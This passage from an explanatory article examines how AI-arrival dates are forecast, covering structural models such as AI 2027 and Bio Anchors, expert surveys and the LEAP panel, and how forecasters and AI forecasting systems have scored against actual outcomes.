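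He also varied his parameters one at a time. The date depended mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Even a severe value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, β = 0.9, moved the median only to 2034. To reach 2036 by slowing automation alone, he had to assume that raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The balance between labour and computing power mattered surprisingly little, because both grow so quickly in the model that progress is fast whichever one counts for more.

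### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader objection was that nobody should make life decisions based on a model without strong theoretical reasons or a good record against data, and that this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. That person is making an assumption about when AI will arrive either way, late if they ignore it and possibly soon if they avoid long commitments. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter, because an equal chance of arrival in each of the next thousand years calls for very different plans from a modest chance in the next five. The group thinks that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that combining intuition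 with a model is better.

This supports building models more than it supports trusting a particular date. titotal also complained that readers would take the scenario's graphs for rigorous extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Alexander had compared new AI systems with a published curve that didn't come from the model. The group apologized and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Publishing the code did let strangers correct the model, which they couldn't have done with a hunch. One reader, in *The practical value of flawed models*, describes having set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero before the critique appeared.

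### The December 2025 rebuild

The errors that titotal and Johnson corrected were only part of what was wrong with the earlier model. The AI Futures Model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the earlier model's main version did and just over three years later than the September 2028 date the earlier model gave if time horizons grew exponentially.

Only about seven months of the five-year difference came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from corrections to the model. For example, the old equations had no term for ideas getting harder to find, so doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of progress.

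Each run of the old model drew new parameter values but used the same equations, so the spread of dates left out the chance that the equations were wrong, no matter how many runs there were. The new model gave only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

A forecaster can allow for this by adding a separate error for the equations. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical, then

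total spread = √(parameter spread² + equation error²)

For example, if the parameter spread is two years and the equation error is three, the total is 3.6 years. The equation error is hard to estimate, and the changes between versions of a model are one of the few guides to it. Lifland uses his judgement to allow for this error. In April 2025 his two models gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030, partly because he expected unknown factors to cause delays.

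The rebuild seemed to prove him right, but errors can also make a forecast too late. The forecasters' medians moved earlier twice in the next eight months, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues called the current AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". The allowance for unknown errors should widen the forecast toward both earlier and later dates.

### How Bio Anchors missed by twenty years

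Cotra's 2020 report, which based its date on the computation needed to train a brain, had a sounder structure, but its forecast failed mainly because of one number. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares the report's inputs with what has happened since, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's later model.

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she projected, and algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

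The 30% came mainly from one paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities she cared about. Her adjustment explains roughly a third of the error. The rest arose because progress on an old, easy task turned out to be much slower than at the frontier.

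Small errors in a growth rate compound. Alexander estimates that computation must grow by about twelve factors of ten from its 2020 level to reach human-level AI. That takes almost 22 years at constant growth of 3.6-fold a year, and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the required computation changes the date by less than two years. Many critics still focused on that requirement, including Cotra's odd estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible of Cotra's anchors for the requirement barely changes the result. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

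Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had researched least, and she gave readers a tool for changing its value. But her model used fixed values for growth rates like this one, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warned that this made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Drawing the growth rate from a wide range would have shown how much the model's dates depended on it, and where another month of research would have been most useful.

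One commenter suspected that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable again. There is no evidence that she made adjustments like this, but a sensitivity test couldn't detect them. One safeguard is to estimate inputs without seeing the date they produce. Lifland did this in part for *d*, judging how hard successive doublings would be before he knew what his answers implied for the curve.

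Crox could trace the error in Cotra's date to one input only because Cotra had published all her inputs. That is a reason to publish an estimate even when it has many caveats. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argued that nobody should publish such an estimate, and recalled leaving a figure out of a market report because it needed too many caveats.

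### What models add to the other routes

Two people who disagree about the date a structural model gives can enter each other's values and find out which value causes the disagreement. With the time-horizon anchor it is often *d*, so they can limit their argument to *d*, though they may not settle it. This is harder to do with the other methods, because survey respondents seldom give their reasons, and the reasoning behind a rescaled scenario is implicit in the spacing of its events, which makes it hard to test.

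Forecasters can also use a model to estimate how the date of AC would change if one thing were different, for example if companies stopped expanding their data centres in 2028 or if ideas became harder to find twice as quickly. The AI Futures Project did this when it ran its model with and without the expected slowdown in computing power and staff to correct the dates from *AI 2027*. Such estimates account only for what the equations include. titotal lists the supply of data, regulation, investment and the distribution of talented staff among the factors that the *AI 2027* model left out.

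Only a model can extend known relationships to conditions that nobody has observed, such as AI doing all the research at a leading company. It also predicts intermediate values, so a forecaster can check whether uplift is rising as expected well before AC arrives. There are no past data to run the model on for the period between AC and superintelligence, so its estimate of that period's length depends entirely on its equations and on guesses about their parameters.

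## Reading expert surveys and panels

The date from an expert survey depends on who answers, how the organisers word the question and how they merge the answers into one curve, and any of these can make it wrong. Changing the wording alone can move the date by decades. The organisers don't need a structural model or a scenario, so the date can't be wrong because of a bug in a model or the spacing of a scenario's events.

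### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey that Grace and colleagues reported. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed the authors who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 92% of them, about 20,000 people. It first wrote to two random groups of about 1,000 and offered payment to only one of them. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people, 15% of those reached, answered at least one question.

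Fewer than one in six of the people invited answered the survey, so the result could mislead if their views differ from those of the people who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace (2025) defends the sample in *FAQ*, noting that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started reached the final page, so few people can have left because they disliked the questions.

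The team also looked up the backgrounds of many who didn't respond. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. Those of them who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. These comparisons can't show whether people with the same background but different opinions responded at different rates.

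The Forecasting Research Institute hand-picked the experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). At its launch in 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Nobody can calculate how well a hand-picked panel represents experts in general, but the institute surveys the same people every month, so it can compare their forecasts with events and with their own earlier answers.

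### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and another 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL). Their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording and not from differences between the two groups.

The team also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave the chance within a stated number of years, the fixed-years framing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

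| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically answered 2043. Those asked for the probability within a set number of years typically gave only 30% for 20 years, which is also 2043, and 50% for 40 years, which is 2063. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers. The difference may arise because people asked when the chance will reach 10% have to name some year, while people asked about the next ten years can answer zero, as at least half of them did for FAOL.

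It isn't obvious which framing is right, or whether to ask about tasks or occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap but makes it look less strange than it is, because it describes HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts used a much stronger standard, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply. Under the weaker standard, a long wait for full automation would have been reasonable.

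Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results, since someone who thought the chance was a tiny fraction of a percent would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also knows of only one study that found the effect. If the effect is real, the least reliable part of a timeline survey is the small chance that respondents give to the next few years, which matters to anyone preparing for an early arrival.

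### Merging thousands of answers

The headline date is the year in which the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. Each curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through a respondent's three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed.

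The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years works badly because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem but gives a lot of influence to whichever side is in the minority. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 98%. The mean is 39%, which none of them gave, and the median is 10%.

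Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL is split, with one cluster of respondents putting its probability by 2080 and by 2100 near zero and another putting it near certainty. The first group pulls the average down so much that the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers and take the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the two definitions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He also found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so the date most readers know, 2047, is the earlier of the two. The same survey can support 2047 (HLMI), 2073 (combined) or 2116 (FAOL), and none of these dates shows how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities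 ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

All of these answers date from October 2023. Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". Her article was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026, and the 2024 results don't appear to have come out since. A forecaster who wants anything more recent has to use the panel.

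### The panel's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

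A footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard that is close to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The institute says it gave respondents the longer definition, which requires less skill than TED-AI but adds the conditions on cost and sale.

Under this definition, AGI doesn't exist until it is on sale, and a company might build such a system but keep it for its own use. Governments could also delay a sale by blocking the system's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the next wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's AGI date therefore includes delays that the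 AI Futures Project now leaves out of its forecasts.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

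### From a conditional date to an overall one

It is tempting to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but that leaves out the first step. The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees that AGI has arrived before 2100, so the two answers have to be multiplied:

chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
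|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 40% by 2047. The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that around 2057. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and cases where AGI exists but most of the panel doesn't call it AGI.

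These overall figures are approximate because the institute published a separate median for each question, and the expert with the median answer to the first may not have the median answer to the second. A hypothetical panel of three experts shows how much this could matter.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
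| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 20%. If A had 20% and C had 50% in the second column, the median overall forecast would be 50%.

People who doubt that AGI will arrive this century probably also expect it to come late if it does. The same experts would then be in the middle on both questions, and 40% would be about right. The institute could avoid relying on this assumption by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

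Medians also hide disagreement. The years 2039 and 2065 are the quartiles of a typical expert's own forecast, so the gap between them measures that expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on its first waves, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to individual uncertainty and half to disagreement. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead would give a wider distribution and probably more than 20% by 2039, since in the AI Impacts data the mean was higher than the median for the early years.

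The panel's date looks surprisingly late compared with the older survey's. HLMI should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers. Yet the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, about ten years before the panel's overall date for AGI. The gap doesn't show that experts became more sceptical during three years of rapid progress. The two groups have different members, AI Impacts averaged probabilities while the institute took medians, and the panel was forecasting its own agreement as well as the technology.

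### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute had asked an earlier question that panelists' future opinions would settle, and it misreported the answers as probabilities. In the first wave, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow. When the institute announced its first results in November 2025, it wrote that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

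A reader objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the same way, two panelists can both answer 23% while believing very different things. One may be certain of a muddled outcome that 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for it at all. The second panelist might also answer zero, because zero is the most likely share. The average vote share is

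chance of rapid progress × share who would then vote "rapid" + chance of anything else × share who would vote "rapid" anyway

and nobody can work backwards from this sum to the first term without knowing the other two.

The reader also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, so the 28% also covers every slower outcome.

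One of the white paper's authors immediately agreed that the results should mention the "best match" wording, but at first defended calling the numbers probabilities. The author explained that no objective test can settle which scenario came true, and that asking about the panel's later judgement lets the institute score answers and reward accurate ones. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* models, joined the argument and helped change the institute's mind. By 2 December the institute had rewritten both the white paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

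The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. This is a real probability, though of a vote rather than of AGI itself. However, the institute planned to run the panel only through 2028, and the median forecast is for a vote in 2050, so panelists must imagine who would be voting. They must also consider whether experts would recognise AGI when it arrived or argue about it for years.

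### Later waves

The summaries of the next two waves contain no new AGI date. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, contains another two-step forecast that is easy to misread. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035.

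Wave 10 followed from 16 June to 7 July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for health, growth and life satisfaction under different speeds of AI progress. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Forecasts like this assume a speed of progress, so they don't help estimate how likely that speed is.

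### What a large group adds

The panel's result doesn't depend on one profession's outlook. When the institute compared its four groups of experts in pairs on the early questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than people in the AI industry, though individuals within each group disagreed widely.

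The panelists also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three waves. In Wave 9, those who expected an early government restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, while those who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. A reader who knows that one of these reasons is out of date can discount the forecasts based on it.

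Surveys can also cover the period after human-level AI. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would follow HLMI. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. In Lifland's simulations, which start from the easier milestone of an Automated Coder, superintelligence had a 26% chance of arriving within one year. The survey result suggests that most AI researchers don't expect the fast takeoff that the modellers do, but only 282 people answered, and they may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

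Respondents have little to gain from being right about distant dates. AI Impacts paid them $50 for taking part, whatever they answered. The Forecasting Research Institute can reward accuracy on questions it can settle within a few years, but it can't soon reward a good forecast about 2050. Practice on short-range questions may help, though the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that near-term AI progress has also been faster than its panel predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated this progress more than AI experts did.

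Repeating a question is more informative than asking it once, because a bias in the wording should affect both answers similarly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for FAOL from 2164 to 2116. Some of that change could be due to inviting authors from six venues instead of two. The panel measures change better because the institute can compare each person's old and new answers.

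So far it has done this for a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

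That is a small change for a period when AI coding agents improved faster than the AI Futures Project had expected. But a large group that changes its mind slowly is also less likely to swing back and forth as Kokotajlo did, when his dates moved later by more than two years in 2025 and then earlier by about two years in 2026. A single set of answers is not enough to tell whether the panel is also slow to change its mind about AGI, and those answers were already seven months old by December 2026.

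## Checking forecasters against what happened

The panel's dates for AGI are decades away, so nobody can grade them yet. Experts and superforecasters have also forecast nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and many of those forecasts can now be graded. The grades show who has been accurate over a few years, but it is harder to tell whether that accuracy makes anyone's date for AGI more believable.

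A common grade for a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's grade is the average over all questions, so it depends heavily on which questions are on the list. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, so a long list of unlikely events that never happened would give almost everyone an excellent grade.

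### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

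Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
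| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives 65. The tests aren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected would raise all four results together. A ratio of 65 from independent tests would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better, but the actual evidence is probably much closer in strength to a single surprising result.

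Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to the full set partly because they did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

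The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. They were more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow, so their lead on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid change more than special insight.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy matched the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The result is a reason to start AI timeline forecasts from a trend and depart from it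 only with a good argument.

### A survey that was nearly right about benchmarks

A very different group answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they represent people who follow AI closely.

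The last column of the table shows the change the median respondent expected divided by the change that occurred. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a lower value means the respondent expected too little change. The starting values include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Indicator | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Expected change ÷ actual change |
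|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
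| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7–9 |

Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close before correcting the outcome upwards. Compared with the corrected figure, respondents underestimated the improvement by about a quarter. They underestimated the improvement on Cybench by more than two fifths. Some had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the attention these would attract.

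The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought the December total to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

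Respondents expected public concern to rise far more than it did. Epoch suspects that many picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

### The 80% time horizon

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. According to the institute, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

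Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months requires doubling every seven months, the rate METR had measured up to mid-2024, before progress sped up. The panelists may have trusted the longer record or expected the recent speedup to fade. Doubling every four months from the same starting point would give about six hours.

Their longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. An expert who expects 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours at the start of 2030 is assuming a doubling time of 29 months, about four times as long as in the forecast for 2026. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above METR's May figure, so AI would reach it by late October 2026 if each doubling took four months.

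It is unclear whether AI did. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's latest 80% horizon was still 3 hours 6 minutes in October, because METR had given no 80% figure for any newer frontier model. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but these are for 50% success on new tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it would be about five and a half hours.

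Other methods give very different answers. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

This makes the panel hard to grade. If the institute relies on METR's published figures and METR adds none before the new year, the forecast of 3.4 hours will look very accurate, mainly because nobody measured the later models. The measurement also depends on how METR treats failed human attempts at a task. ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28–47%. For Mythos Preview, that means 4.0 to 4.6 hours, so AI would have passed the panel's forecast before the survey closed.

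### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that anything company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 1.

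The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which Todd cites, the median researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

He was also too low on FrontierMath, where he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He blames two mistakes. He put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, but on a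 logarithmic curve it is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

Todd started with questions from an article he had published in March 2025 and the forecasts he had made for the panel, then added prominent misses such as the one in mathematics, so the questions aren't a random sample. Most concern benchmarks and revenue, which have moved fastest. He notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. If he had included more questions about the wider economy, the forecasters would have looked less pessimistic.

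Grading before the deadline also favours Todd's conclusion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July, so that forecast is already too low. A forecast that is too high can't be shown wrong until the year is over. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

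Todd's title says that almost everyone underestimated AI, but AI Digest's respondents are an exception. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. At least seven months after they gave it, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Whether forecasters follow AI closely may matter more than whether they are experts or superforecasters.

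Which of those two groups expects faster progress also varies. The 2022 tournament supports Todd's ranking, since superforecasters gave the AI results less than half as much probability as experts did. On the panel's time-horizon questions, however, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts. They also expected AI to beat superforecasters at forecasting sooner. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median date as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses.

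### AI as a forecaster

ForecastBench, the test in that question, belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

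Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for their difficulty. Some superforecasters had earlier pointed out that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the human score by luck. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

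The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system, so AI is better described as level with top human forecasters than ahead of them.

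de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. He works with a company that makes one of them.

A more troubling criticism is that a forecaster could have matched the best entrants on the market questions by copying the market's current probability, which ForecastBench shows to each forecaster. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 entrants tested had done worse than that probability, and that none had reliably done better after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Forecasters can't use the same strategy for the arrival of AGI, because it has no liquid, trustworthy market price.

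*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists harder kinds of question that AI has not yet been shown to handle well, including conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Conditional questions matter for timelines because the panel's AGI date and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are both conditional.

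Causal forecasts are even harder to check. A bad economy might help a party win and then continue after the election, so the party's win would be associated with a bad economy even if the party did no harm. In real life, nobody can observe what would have happened if the other side had won. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

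The third kind is AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one shortly afterward. A forecaster who asks an AI system for an AGI date is therefore relying on it where its record is poor. Alexander adds, however, that some experts don't think AI progress is a special problem for forecasters.

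### From short range to long range

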